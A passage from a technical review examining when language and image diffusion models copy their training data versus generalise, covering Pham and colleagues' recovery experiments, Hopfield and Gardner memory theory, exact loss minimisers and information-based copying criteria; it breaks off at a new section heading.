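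Pham treats the low perplexity at small fractions as only indirect evidence of copying. A model that repeats the same common phrase can also achieve low perplexity. Direct evidence would be easy to get, at least for the smallest training sets, because a computer can quickly compare 100,000 generated sequences with a few thousand training sequences and count the copies.

Pham places the transition point, the last fraction with perfect training recovery, close to the peak of the perplexity curve. If that is about right, perplexity was already rising while the model could still restore every training sentence from a corrupted copy. Text generated from noise had therefore begun to deteriorate before recovery did, presumably because the reverse process was ending somewhere other than at a stored sentence.

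A model can apparently stop reliably producing its training text from noise before it loses the ability to complete that text when given most of it. This inference depends on the positions of a few dashed lines, so it needs to be confirmed by counting copies directly.

Of the three measures, perplexity gives the most independent support for the transition, because it is calculated with another model and concerns ordinary generation instead of repair. Pham points out that its plateau covers about the same range of fractions as the plateau in recovery. This agreement makes it unlikely that the transition is merely a product of how Pham and colleagues set up the recovery test.

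### Is the transition sharp?

Pham and colleagues call the transition "sharp" in the introduction to their paper, and Pham repeats the word in the thesis. The change is large. For Tiny at t = 0.25, training recovery falls from 100% to about 50%. But there is little evidence that the change is abrupt.

The transition point doesn't show how sharp the change is, because it marks only where the decline in training recovery begins. If training recovery were perfect up to 2% of the corpus, the transition point would be 2% whether recovery then declined slowly and met held-out recovery at 60%, or collapsed completely between 2% and 3%. Measuring the sharpness requires the distance from the start of the decline to the point where the two rates meet, which Pham and colleagues do not report.

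The criterion is also sensitive to rounding. At t = 0.25 and a sequence length of 128, a sample of 5,000 sequences contains about 160,000 corrupted tokens. A model could get almost 800 of them wrong and still have a recovery rate that rounds to 100%. There is also only one transition point for each model size, although the transition should depend on the noise level too. A lightly corrupted sentence is easier to restore than a heavily corrupted one, so its recovery may stay perfect at larger dataset sizes.

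How abrupt a change looks also depends on the scale of the plot. A decline between 1% and 10% of the corpus looks steep on a linear axis from 0 to 100%. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, the same decline is a gentle slope covering a quarter of the plot. Both plots are accurate, but a tenfold increase in data is large.

In physics, "sharp" has a stricter meaning. A phase transition, such as the freezing of water, is gradual in a small system and becomes steeper as the system grows. In an infinitely large system, it happens at a single point. The equivalent test here would be to divide each model's training-set sizes by the size at its transition point, so that the three curves line up, and check whether the drop is steeper for Medium than for Tiny. Pham and colleagues do not report this analysis. Three model sizes would be a start, but they are barely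 enough to show a trend.

The experiment also used only one random seed. Repeating the training with a different seed, or with a different selection of sentences for each fraction, might move the transition by one step on the grid or by several. Without repeats, nobody can tell whether a sudden drop between two neighbouring fractions is a property of the models or an accident of one run. The fractions vary smoothly enough for a long, consistent trend to be convincing without repeats, but a claim about steepness is much less secure because it depends on a few neighbouring points. All the models also learned from the same corpus of news sentences, and text with more repetition or a wider range of subjects could well produce a different curve.

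Other researchers could fill some of these gaps with the released files, which include everything needed to resume training. Anyone with suitable hardware can measure the width of the transition in the existing models, or train some of them for longer to see whether the transition moves. Testing new seeds would require training new models, but a dozen Tiny models around the transition point would give a rough idea of the variation between seeds, using a small fraction of the original experiment's compute.

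### How the claims changed

Successive descriptions of the work became more cautious. An early abstract, which ICLR lists under the title *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories*, described a "phase transition". The abstract of the first full version, from April 2026, called the transition "sharp" and recommended conditional entropy as a practical way to detect it "in deployed models". The later abstract listed by ICML and the abstract of the revised paper omit both "sharp" and "in deployed models", though the revised paper still uses "sharp" in its introduction and conclusion. The page with the released models still carries the old abstract, with its stronger claims.

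The revision added the perplexity results, along with warnings that good recovery of held-out text does not prove that a basin exists and that recovery is different from getting a model to output its training text unaided.

Withdrawing the claim about deployed models was the right decision. The largest model in the experiment has 384 million parameters, and the clearest entropy signal comes from models that had memorised their entire training set. A large public model is more likely to have memorised only some passages, so its average entropy over many sequences could look normal. The comparison also requires a sample of the training text, which developers have but outsiders usually don't. A developer could look for individual training passages with unusually low entropy, but would need similar passages that the model had never seen to separate memorised passages from merely predictable ones,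 such as legal boilerplate. Pham and colleagues have not tested this use of entropy.

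## Memory networks: why stored examples become recoverable and unseen ones follow

The language models of Pham and colleagues could restore only their training text when trained on little data, but restored new text equally well when trained on enough. Much simpler networks, which physicists can analyse mathematically, show both behaviours. The analysis explains fairly completely why basins form around training examples and shrink as the examples multiply. Its explanation of why unseen examples become recoverable depends more on analogy.

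### Hopfield's network and its limit

The physicist John Hopfield described the classical associative memory in 1982. An associative memory stores patterns as attractors and retrieves a whole pattern from a damaged copy. Hopfield's network has N units, each with the value +1 or −1, so a pattern is like a black-and-white picture with N pixels. Each pair of units i and j has a connection of strength W_ij. To store P patterns, multiply the values of the two units in each pattern x and add up the products:

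W_ij = (1/N) · Σ_x x_i x_j

The product of two units' values is +1 if they agree in a pattern and −1 if they differ, so the connection between them records how often they agree. This is Hebb's rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active together.

Retrieval starts from a damaged pattern s and updates one unit at a time. Each unit adds up the values of the others, weighted by the connections, and takes the sign of the total:

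s_i ← sign(Σ_{j≠i} W_ij s_j)

The energy of a state is −½ Σ_{i≠j} W_ij s_i s_j. Because W_ij equals W_ji, updating one unit at a time never raises the energy, so the network eventually comes to rest. If all units update at once, the network can instead switch back and forth between two states.

Whether the network settles at a stored pattern depends on how many patterns it holds. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) explains this by splitting the total input to a unit into signal and noise. If the network is exactly at one stored pattern, that pattern contributes a signal of about 1 in the right direction. The other patterns contribute random amounts, which add up to noise with a typical size of √(P/N), where P is the number of patterns and N the number of units. With 1,000 units and 50 patterns, the noise is about 0.22 and almost never outweighs the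 signal. With 138 patterns, it is about 0.37, and roughly four units in a thousand take the wrong value.

Hopfield found by experiment that a network of N units could hold about 0.15N patterns. In 1987 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated a limit of about 0.138N for large networks. At the limit, the network still settles with fewer than 2% of its units wrong. Beyond it, wrong units cause errors in others until the network can no longer retrieve any stored pattern, old or new.

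Hopfield networks also have spurious states, which are attractors that nobody stored. Some are mixtures of stored patterns. A mixture of three, for example, gives each unit the value it has in at least two of them. It matches each of the three in about three quarters of its positions, and it can itself be an attractor. Other spurious states resemble no stored pattern. Pham recounts that researchers long treated spurious states as defects, and that Hopfield and colleagues proposed an "unlearning" procedure in 1983 to suppress them. Image diffusion models produce something similar in the transition from copying to generalising.

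### Basins without an energy

In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated that the best possible connections could store 2N random patterns, more than 14 times as many as Hebb's rule can. Finding good connections requires training, for example by having each unit learn to predict its own value from the values of all the others.

Pham and colleagues use this set-up as a simplified model of language diffusion. Let f_ℓ = Σ_{m≠ℓ} W_ℓm s_m be the total that reaches unit ℓ. The network gives the unit's two possible values the probabilities

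p(s_ℓ | other units) = e^(s_ℓ f_ℓ) / (e^(f_ℓ) + e^(−f_ℓ))

A total of 1, for example, gives the value +1 a probability of 88%. Now write M_ℓ(x) = x_ℓ f_ℓ for the margin of unit ℓ on pattern x. The margin is positive if the total has the right sign, and large if it has the right sign by a long way. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of each correct value, summed over the units and averaged over the patterns:

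loss = (1/P) · Σ_x Σ_ℓ log(1 + e^(−2M_ℓ(x)))

Statisticians call the quantity that this training maximises the conditional likelihood, or pseudo-likelihood. To reduce the loss, gradient descent changes each connection in proportion to

(1/P) · Σ_x x_ℓ x_m · (1 − tanh M_ℓ(x))

The product x_ℓ x_m is Hebb's rule again. The factor in brackets, which Pham and colleagues call a penalty, weights each pattern. If all connections start at zero, every margin is zero and every penalty is 1, so the first training step is exactly Hebb's rule. The penalty falls to 0.24 at a margin of 1 and to 0.005 at a margin of 3, but a pattern on the wrong side, with a margin of −1, has a penalty of 1.76. Training therefore soon depends mostly on the patterns closest to failure, and secure patterns have almost no effect.

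When every margin is positive, the loss can still fall if all the connections grow in proportion. This growth doesn't change where the greedy updates lead, because those updates depend only on signs. But it makes the loss depend more and more on the smallest margin, since the terms for larger margins shrink exponentially faster. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that training of this kind tends towards the connections that make the smallest margin as large as possible relative to the overall size of the connections. The remaining shortfall shrinks very slowly, only as the logarithm of the training time grows.

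A large margin creates a basin of attraction around a stored pattern. If some of a unit's inputs are wrong, its total input changes, but the unit still takes the right value as long as the change is smaller than its margin. If this holds for every unit, one round of updates restores the whole pattern.

This argument doesn't involve energy, so it works even if W_ℓm differs from W_mℓ, as it normally does in a network trained this way, because each unit learns its incoming connections separately. Without that symmetry, Hopfield's energy no longer guarantees that the network comes to rest from every starting point, but a stored pattern can still have a basin. D'Amico and colleagues compared the two cases in networks of 1,000 units and found that the basins were at least as large with asymmetric connections as with symmetric ones. This makes sense because requiring symmetry limits the solutions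 training can find.

### How much damage a margin allows

Gardner's theory also gives the largest margin available at each load γ, the number of random patterns per unit. Rescale the connections into each unit so that their squares add up to 1, and call the smallest margin κ. Then

1/γ = (1 + κ²) · Φ(κ) + κ · φ(κ)

where Φ(κ) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below κ, and φ(κ) is the height of the curve there. For κ = 1, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.841 + 0.242, or 1.925, so the load is 0.52.

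When damage flips an input, that input's contribution to the total changes by twice its size. If a share ρ of the inputs flips, these changes add up to a random amount with a typical size of 2√ρ. Pham and colleagues therefore expect a pattern to survive as long as κ > 2√ρ, or equivalently ρ < κ²/4.

| Smallest margin κ | Load γ | Patterns in a network of 250 units | Estimated share of flipped values tolerated |
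|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 130 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 240 | 6% |
| 0 | 2 | 500 | 0% |

Increasing the number of stored patterns from 130 to 240 cuts the amount of damage the network can repair to a quarter. With 500 patterns, the network keeps each intact pattern unchanged but can't repair even slight damage. Hebb's rule would fail at about 35 patterns in a network of this size.

The result is an estimate of the basin's size, not the lower bound Pham and colleagues call it, because it compares the margin with the typical noise rather than the worst case. If the noise follows a bell curve and its typical size equals the margin, a unit that only just meets the margin takes the wrong value about one time in six. Later updates may correct or spread the error. The estimate also becomes impossible at loads below about 0.34, where it implies that the network could repair a pattern after more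 than half its values had flipped, even though the damaged copy would be closer to the pattern's exact opposite.

Their simulation with networks of 250 units still supports the estimate. They calculated it for both the largest margin possible in theory and the margin that training reached, which was smaller because training converges slowly. At every load tested, the measured basin was larger than the estimate based on the margin reached. D'Amico and colleagues found large basins at a load of 0.4, nearly three times Hopfield's limit, but their basins shrank rapidly towards zero above a load of 1. Gardner's formula gives a margin of 0.47 at a load of 1, enough to tolerate only about 5% of flips, and incomplete training would reduce this further.

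The basins around the language models' training text shrank in much the same way. This supports the margin explanation, but not very strongly, because almost any memory of limited size would get worse at repairing corrupted examples as it filled up.

### Why unseen examples need structured data

Random patterns cannot explain why basins grow around unseen examples. Each value in a random pattern is set by a coin toss, so the stored patterns contain no information about a new one. Sentences are different because they share words, grammar and subject matter.

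Negri, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*, gave Hopfield's network data with a simple hidden structure. They started with D random patterns f_1 to f_D, called features, and made each example by mixing them:

x = sign(c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + … + c_D f_D)

The coefficients c_k are random and differ between examples. The network receives only the examples, which it stores using Hebb's rule. When there are far too many examples to retrieve individually, the features can still become attractors.

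This happens because Hebb's rule adds up products of each example's features. The product of two different features is as likely to be added as subtracted, so these products largely cancel over many examples, while the product of a feature with itself is always added and so accumulates. After enough examples, the connections are close to those of a network that had stored the features directly.

In *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024) then studied what happens to mixtures the network has never stored. They simulated networks of 32,000 units, with a fixed number L of features in each example. They started the network at a training example, an unseen example or a feature, ran it until its state stopped changing, and measured how much of the starting pattern remained.

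With few examples, the network left training examples unchanged, as an ordinary memory should. With more, it became overloaded and the training examples became unstable, while the features became stable. With still more, the training examples regained their stability, and unseen examples became stable too.

Kalaj and colleagues explain this through spurious states. Once the network has in effect stored the features, a mixture of three features can be an attractor for the same reason that a mixture of three stored patterns can be one in Hopfield's original network. Every example is a mixture of features, whether or not the network has stored it, so spurious states, a defect in the original network, allow this one to generalise. The transition points they calculated for mixtures of three, five and seven features agreed well with the simulations.

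The transition takes more examples when each example mixes more features (L) or when there are more features in total (D). The limited number of examples causes noise that shrinks as more arrive. Interference between features adds noise of about √(LD/N), where N is the number of units in the network, and more data does not remove it. This interference limits how many features the network can handle. A network with four times as many units can handle about four times as many features if L is fixed, but only about twice as many if every example mixes all the features.

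Pham and colleagues are generous in citing this work as a case in which new attractors form while memorisation of the training data "persists", because the training examples first lose their stability. Kalaj and colleagues conclude that the network must use a different mechanism when the examples regain stability. A training example is then stable because it is a mixture of learned features, exactly like an unseen one. The language models trained on the full corpus look similar, since they restored training text no better than new text.

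### Digits, proteins and magnets

D'Amico and colleagues looked for the same transition in networks trained by conditional likelihood. When the examples were mixtures of three random features, this training made unseen examples stable under a wider range of conditions than Hebb's rule did. The networks could also store more examples than Gardner's limit of two per unit for random patterns, because examples that share features are easier to store.

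They then tested handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 black-and-white pixels. When trained on few images, the network left those images unchanged. When trained on many, it changed about 15 of the 196 pixels in both training and unseen images (a final overlap of about 0.85 with the starting image), and the results still looked very much like the original digits.

Proteins, which are chains of amino acids, were harder. Their sequences resemble text with an alphabet of 20 letters, plus a symbol for gaps. D'Amico and colleagues used two protein families, with sequences 76 and 202 positions long. The networks preserved their training sequences up to a load between 1 and 10. At large loads, they kept only 55% to 60% of the positions in an undamaged sequence, whether or not they had trained on it. This is more than two natural members of the same family typically share, so the attractors are related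 to the unseen sequences.

Their last test illustrates how a score well below 100% can be the right one. They generated data from a spin glass, a model of a magnet in which some neighbouring units tend to align and others tend to oppose each other. Because they had set the connections, they could compare the trained network with the true model. Memorisation ended at a load somewhat above 1. At high loads, the trained network changed unseen configurations about as much as the true model did, so even a perfect model of this data would not preserve every example. The language experiment has no known true model for this comparison.

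D'Amico and colleagues measured basins systematically only for random patterns. For structured data, they mostly started from undamaged examples. Kalaj and colleagues also started from undamaged examples. Both studies therefore provide good evidence that unseen examples become stable, or nearly so, but much less evidence of how much damage the network can repair. Pham and colleagues tested repair more directly by corrupting unseen text and testing whether their models could restore it.

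### Learning rules and storing facts at once

In Kalaj and colleagues' network, generalisation replaces the memory of individual examples. A useful language model needs both generalisation and memory. For example, English has a rule that turns "jump" into "jumped", but a speaker has to remember that "go" becomes "went".

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study this combination in a classification task. Each input is a list of d random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. A hidden rule, the sign of a weighted sum of those numbers, sets most of the labels. The remaining fraction ε of labels are random and stand for facts. The learner is not told which labels are random. Farné and colleagues measure its error on new inputs that follow the rule and, separately, its error in recalling the random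 labels.

The learner cannot distinguish facts from mistakes in the data, and it would score better on an ordinary test by ignoring the facts. The separate recall score penalises forgetting them.

A perceptron, which outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs, can't both learn the rule and store the random labels well. If it found the rule exactly, it would get half of the random labels wrong. It can store all the labels if there are few enough of them. When every label is random and the perceptron trains on a standard loss that rewards a margin, the limit is two labels per input dimension, the same as Gardner's limit for memory networks. With 10% random labels, the equation of Farné and colleagues gives a limit of about 3.8 labels per input dimension. But storing the random labels distorts the rule the perceptron learns, and no setting of the perceptron made the errors on both the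 rule and the random labels reasonably low.

Larger models have room for both. Farné and colleagues analyse kernel methods, which label an input by comparing it with every training input. If r is the similarity between two inputs, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the kernels they study behave like

K(r) = a·r + b·r²

With 1,000 dimensions, two random inputs typically have a similarity of about 0.03 in magnitude, which squares to about 0.001. The squared term is therefore close to zero unless the model compares an input with itself, so this term can store a label for one training input with little effect on the others. The linear term learns the rule by combining weak evidence from many inputs. The balance between a and b determines how the model divides its capacity between storing labels and learning the rule.

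In the main example, 10% of the labels are random and there are about 2.2 training inputs per dimension. No method could get the error on new inputs below 20.1%. The ReLU kernel came within about a quarter of a percentage point of this limit at its best setting, and it could recall the random labels almost perfectly while still generalising well. The erf kernel did not do both at once, so extra capacity alone isn't enough. In a version of the task built from CIFAR-10 photographs, kernels still had to trade recall against generalisation, while deeper networks that learned their own features largely avoided this trade-off.

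This is a better precedent than the Hopfield results for a model that both memorises and generalises. It probably corresponds most closely to the intermediate training fractions in the language experiment, but the comparison is loose because labelling an input is much simpler than writing a sentence. The recovery rate for text also counts both tokens that follow from general patterns and tokens that a model could only have memorised. Planting random strings in the training text would be one way to separate them.

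### From binary units to a transformer

The training loss is the strongest link between these small networks and a language diffusion model, which is usually a transformer. Like the binary network, the diffusion model predicts each value separately, and its loss penalises giving the correct value a low probability, but it chooses from a whole vocabulary instead of two options. Neither network requires an energy function.

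The worked numbers don't carry over to transformers, because Gardner's formula and the proof about the largest margin apply to units that simply add up their weighted inputs. A transformer passes its input through many layers and uses the same weights at every position, and Pham and colleagues offer no equivalent formula for this case.

The two also differ in what they train on. The binary network trains only on intact patterns, so its ability to repair damage is a by-product of the margin. A diffusion model trains on damaged sequences at every noise level, and its loss directly rewards restoring them, so we would expect basins around its training sentences even without the margin argument. Pham and colleagues connect their binary loss only to the part of the diffusion loss for almost undamaged text. They suspect that the other parts widen the basins, which seems likely, but they have not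 tested this.

Memory networks and diffusion models also retrieve examples differently. A memory network applies the same rule until nothing changes, so we can tell when it has reached an attractor. A diffusion model follows a schedule that makes random replacements rarer as the noise level falls. Physicists call this annealing, by analogy with the atoms in a metal, which move less as it cools. When the schedule ends, the sequence stops changing whether or not it has reached an attractor.

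The explanation for unseen examples is the most speculative part of the comparison. Kalaj and colleagues knew the features in their data because they had created them. In text, the counterparts might be common phrases and sentence structures that a model can combine into new sentences. Pham and colleagues do not identify such features in their models, so the idea that language diffusion models generalise by mixing learned features remains a hypothesis.

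## Why a perfectly fitted model would always copy, and what prevents it

The model that minimises the diffusion training loss on a given training set can be written as a short formula, and it copies its training examples unless the dataset is impossibly large. It therefore provides a baseline for the language experiment of Pham and colleagues. Wherever their networks stopped copying, something had prevented training from reaching the minimum.

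### The exact minimiser

Suppose the network receives a damaged sequence z, and its source is one of n training sequences x_1 to x_n. Training draws each of them equally often, so by Bayes' rule the probability that x_i is the source is

w_i(z) = q(z | x_i) / Σ_{j = 1 to n} q(z | x_j)

where q(z | x_i) is the probability that the noise turns x_i into z. The loss is lowest when the network gives each token exactly the probability that it is the correct one. To find that probability for a position, add up the weights w_i(z) of all the training sequences that have the token there.

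Suppose the training set has three sentences: "it was the best of times", "it was the worst of times" and "she left the house at noon". The vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, noise leaves half of a sentence's tokens unchanged on average, and the damaged sentence is "it was the lantern of times". The first two sentences match it in five places, so each gets a weight of almost exactly one half. The third matches only at "the" and gets less than a trillionth. The exact minimiser therefore gives "best" and "worst" a probability of 50% each. It gives "end" zero probability because no training sentence has "end" in that position.

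For photographs, the loss is a squared difference, and the best estimate of the clean photograph is the weighted average Σ w_i(z) · x_i. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, set out this solution in full. Gaussian noise makes each weight proportional to

exp(−|z − √α · x_i|² / (2(1 − α)))

Small differences between photographs add up over thousands of values. Suppose two photographs of 3,072 values differ by 0.1 at every value, and α is 0.5, so the noise is ten times as large as the difference. Each value alone is only weak evidence of which photograph was corrupted, but all 3,072 together typically give odds of about 5 million to one in favour of the true source.

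The weights become more unequal as the noise falls. Hunt and colleagues describe a feedback loop in the reverse process, in which the picture moves towards the training photographs with the most weight, and this increases their weight further until one photograph has all of it. The exact minimiser therefore ends at a training example even when it starts from pure noise.

### How few tokens identify a training sequence

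Under uniform noise, a position shows its original token with probability α + (1 − α)/K, where K is the vocabulary size, and any other particular token with probability (1 − α)/K. Each place where a training sequence matches the damaged one therefore multiplies its odds of being the source by

1 + Kα / (1 − α)

With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a match at one position multiplies a training example's likelihood, relative to a mismatch, by about 50,000 when half the tokens are intact and by about 1,000 when only 2% are.

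LM1B has about 30 million sentences. If each is one training sequence, the intact tokens must contribute a log-odds of 17.2 to make the true source more likely than all the other sentences combined. At α = 0.02, an average of 2.56 tokens out of 128 are intact, and each contributes log 1,027, or 6.93. The total is 17.8, slightly more than needed. The exact break-even point is α = 0.0195.

This assumes that unrelated sequences match nowhere. If all tokens were equally common, about 100 of the 30 million would match the damaged sequence in two places by chance, and usually none would match in three. These chance matches raise the break-even point to about 2.2%. Common words raise it further, because a surviving "the" fits so many sequences that it multiplies the odds by only about 20. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word is a tenth as common as the first,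 the break-even point is about 2.6%.

The number of training sequences also depends on how developers prepare the text. They can join sentences to fill all 128 positions, which gives about 7 million sequences, or keep one sentence per sequence and pad the rest with blanks, which leaves only about 30 informative tokens in each. The simple calculation, without chance matches, gives these results:

| Case | Vocabulary | Informative tokens | Training sequences | Break-even share of intact tokens |
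|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 50,257 | 128 | 30 million | 2.0% |
| Vocabulary of the released models | 30,522 | 128 | 30 million | 2.1% |
| Joined sentences | 50,257 | 128 | 7 million | 1.8% |
| Padded sentences | 50,257 | 30 | 30 million | 7.0% |
| 0.0719% of the corpus | 50,257 | 128 | 22,000 | 1.2% |

Padding makes the largest difference, but even with it a perfectly fitted model would still recover the source at t = 0.9, where about 10% of the tokens are intact. The amount of data hardly matters. Using the whole corpus instead of 0.0719% of it gives 1,400 times as many sequences but raises the break-even point only from 1.2% to 2.0%.

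### What the exact minimiser would do in the recovery test

In the recovery test, the exact minimiser would act as a pure copier and restore training text almost perfectly at t = 0.25, at every dataset size in the experiment. The minimum itself barely changes over this range, so training recovery falls because the networks no longer reach it.

On held-out text, the formula gives nearly all the weight to the training sequence that matches the input in the most places, so it would turn the new sentence into one from the training set. The networks trained on very little text behaved much like this.

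The prediction for held-out text is less certain than the one for training text. Suppose the closest training sequence matches a held-out sequence in 20 of 128 places. At t = 0.5, the chance that noise turns the training sequence into the held-out one is about 1 in 10^546, so no training run will include that input. A real network's output for it depends on how the network generalises from the inputs it was trained on. The problem is more extreme in masked diffusion, where a training sequence that differs from the input at even one visible token has a weight of zero. For most held-out inputs, the formula therefore has no candidates and makes no prediction.

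*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) cites a more general result for continuous data, a proof that a model can't have a small loss on both its training set and the data distribution unless the number of training examples is exponential in the dimension (the count of numbers that make up each example). The same paper finds, in models simple enough to solve exactly, that a model can become worse at denoising new examples without generating worse samples.

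### How much data would stop the copying

In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) worked out when a sample generated by the exact minimiser becomes tied to one training example. They divide generation into three stages. At first the sample is close to pure noise and could still become anything. Its broad class, such as pandas or seashores, is then settled, but it isn't yet tied to a particular photograph. In the last stage, which they call collapse, the sample is drawn to one training example and ends there.

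Their argument compares volumes. The noisy versions of one training example fill a shell around it, and the shell grows with the noise. When the noise is high, the shells overlap and cover the region that noisy versions of all possible photographs would fill, so the training set is as good as the full data distribution. When the noise is low, the shells are separate, and a sample in one can only go back to the example at its centre. Collapse happens at the noise level where the total volume of the shells equals the volume of the whole region.

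For n examples made of d independent bell-curve values with a variance of 1, the result of Biroli and colleagues amounts to a threshold on α. Collapse begins once α rises above

1 − n^(−2/d)

With 50,000 pictures of 3,072 values each, the threshold is 0.7%, so the training picture that the sample will copy is determined while the sample is still more than 99% noise. Delaying collapse until α = 0.5 would take about 10^462 pictures. Fewer are needed for real photographs because neighbouring pixels are similar, but the number still grows exponentially with the amount of independent detail.

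Biroli and colleagues tested the prediction with large networks trained on small sets of real images: 2,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet and 200 images of scenes from LSUN. They paused generation at a given noise level, made two copies of the unfinished image and continued each with different random noise. If both copies ended at the same training image, generation had already collapsed by that noise level. They also recorded the point after which the same training image stayed nearest to the sample. The two measurements agreed well with each other and with the volume argument.

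The training sets had to be this small because, with more images, the network could no longer represent the abrupt changes that the exact solution requires at low noise. The theory therefore describes trained networks well in the memorising regime, but networks outside that regime don't reach the solution it describes.

### What keeps networks away from the minimum

Marion and Wu sort the proposed explanations into three families, based on network size, the training procedure and the architecture. These can operate together, and how they interact is still poorly understood.

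The Tiny model can't reach the exact solution on the full corpus because it is too small to store the text. At a perplexity of 30, each token of English carries about 4.9 bits, so a billion words take up roughly 5 billion bits even after good compression. Tiny has 23.7 million parameters of 32 bits each, which hold less than 0.8 billion bits in total.

The training procedure may matter more for larger networks. According to *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), they approach the exact solution only after very long training, so stopping earlier avoids it. Marion and Wu also describe work on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. The exact solution lies in a narrow valley of the loss, which large steps overshoot.

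The architectural explanation has the most precise theory, at least for images. Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli, in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2025), asked what the best possible model would do if each pixel could use only a small patch of the noisy image around it. The formula for the minimiser stays almost the same, but each pixel now has its own set of weights:

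estimate for pixel p = Σ w_i(patch around p) · (value of x_i at p)

The model may give most weight to a photograph of a cat at one pixel and to a truck at a pixel on the other side of the image. The result can be a new image made of pieces from different training images. In a second version, a patch can match any position in a training image, so an eye from the left of one photograph can appear on the right of a new one. Hunt and colleagues report that the theory predicted individual outputs of small convolutional networks, which process images through local filters, with a median r² of about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect pixel-by-pixel match.

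### A criterion based on information

Hunt and colleagues generalise this idea to models in which each pixel sees any limited set of facts about the noisy image. Their criterion uses mutual information, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about something else. Write I for the mutual information between what a pixel sees and the clean image. Picking out one of n equally likely training images takes log n units of information, so

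entropy of the weights = log n − I, if I is less than log n
entropy of the weights = 0, otherwise

If a pixel's view provides less information than log n, where n is the number of training images, the weight is spread over many images. If it provides more, a single training image has all the weight and the model copies the pixel from it. With 10,000 training images, log n is 9.2, so about 67 images share the weight when the view provides 5 units of information, and only one is left when it provides 12.

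To prevent copying, n has to exceed e^I, so the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with how much of the image the model uses, not with the size of the whole image. If a narrower view halves I, the number needed falls to its square root, for example from 100 million to 10,000.

When the output at each pixel depends on the whole image, the criterion becomes the collapse condition of Biroli and colleagues, who derived it exactly only for simple data. Hunt and colleagues prove it for a very wide range of data distributions. The proof assumes that the information provided by different observations varies little around its average, and the boundary becomes exact only as the dataset grows. For a dataset of n images, the error shrinks as log(log n)/log n, which is still about 0.24 for 10,000 images, so tests on real datasets matter.

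For text with equally common tokens, the criterion gives the 2.2% break-even point calculated earlier. It also shows how far real networks are from the exact solution at lower noise. At a perplexity of 30, 128 tokens of English carry about 435 nats of information. Even if the damage at t = 0.25 hid half of that, a perfectly fitted model that took the whole sequence as input would need more than 10^90 training sequences before it stopped copying. The language networks stopped copying with tens of millions of training sequences at most.

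### Tests on images

Hunt and colleagues first checked the criterion on the formula itself, without training a network. Using patches of 5 × 5 pixels and between 256 and 16,384 training images, they calculated how far the entropy of the weights fell below log n at many noise levels. For two kinds of artificial data, they could also calculate the mutual information. The shortfall followed the mutual information closely, then levelled off at log n, as it should when copying begins. For CIFAR-10 and photographs of faces, they could calculate only an upper limit on the mutual information. The results stayed close to that limit, but it gives a looser test of where the boundary lies.

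In a small demonstration that resembles the recovery test, Hunt and colleagues added noise to one training image and one test image, at a level where signal and noise were equally strong, and repaired both using patches of different widths. Patches 5 pixels wide repaired both images poorly. A width of 7, just below the predicted boundary, gave the best repair of the test image. At widths of 15 and above, the model restored the training image perfectly but failed badly on the test image. The training set was fixed, so the model moved from generalising to copying only because it used more of the surrounding image to repair each pixel.

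The theory also helps explain why image models need so little data. When noise is strong, each pixel provides information in proportion to 1/σ², where σ² is the ratio of noise to signal. Doubling σ therefore allows a patch twice as wide, with four times as many pixels, before copying begins. In natural images, the patch width needed to restore the image well grows with σ at almost the same rate. A model can therefore lay out the image with wide patches and add detail with narrower ones as the noise falls, while staying just short of copying.

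Because the two rates differ slightly, larger images still need more data, but not much more. Hunt and colleagues estimate that log n must grow as the image width to a power of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. With a power of 0.1, if 10,000 images were enough at a width of 32 pixels, about 450,000 would be enough at 1,024.

Hunt and colleagues then compared the theory with trained networks, including diffusion transformers, in which every part of an image can influence every other part. They trained each type of network on two separate sets of 10,000 images and gave all the networks the same starting noise. Early in training, networks that had no training images in common produced nearly identical pictures. The patch formula predicted those pictures well, with a median r² between 0.85 and 0.94 after 30 passes through the data, depending on the network and the dataset. The agreement is more impressive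 because they chose the patch widths by testing repair on images set aside from training, not by fitting them to the networks' output.

By 400 passes, r² had fallen to between 0.80 and 0.92, though Hunt and colleagues think the visible change was larger than one would expect from these figures. The pictures no longer looked like mosaics and had become coherent as wholes. After 300 passes, networks trained on separate datasets still produced similar pictures, so they had learned to use distant parts of the image without starting to copy their training images. The patch-based theory can't explain that stage, and it also leaves out other tendencies that a network's architecture or training may introduce.

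### Would the same explanation work for text?

Hunt and colleagues tested only images. Their criterion should also apply to text, because their proof relies on the probability that each training example produces a given observation, and this probability is as well defined for tokens as it is for pixels. That doesn't settle whether trained language models restrict what they use in a similar way.

In text, the natural counterpart of an image patch is a window of neighbouring words. A model that predicts each token from a few words on either side could combine phrases from different training sentences, much as the image model combines patches. But even a short window can identify a single training sequence. With 30 million training sequences, log n is 17.2. At a perplexity of 30, each token carries about 3.4 nats of information, so roughly five undamaged neighbours are enough. The true number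 is probably lower, because words are harder to predict from a short context than a perplexity of 30 implies.

A language model that used only five neighbouring words would miss much of what makes a sentence coherent. The networks of Pham and colleagues are transformers that can use the whole sequence. If they use much more than five words at low noise, what keeps them from copying must be their size, their training or some less obvious restriction on what they extract from the context, rather than a narrow window. One could test this by applying the exact formula to LM1B with windows of different widths and comparing its repairs, token by token, with those of the released models.

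## Dataset-size experiments with image diffusion models

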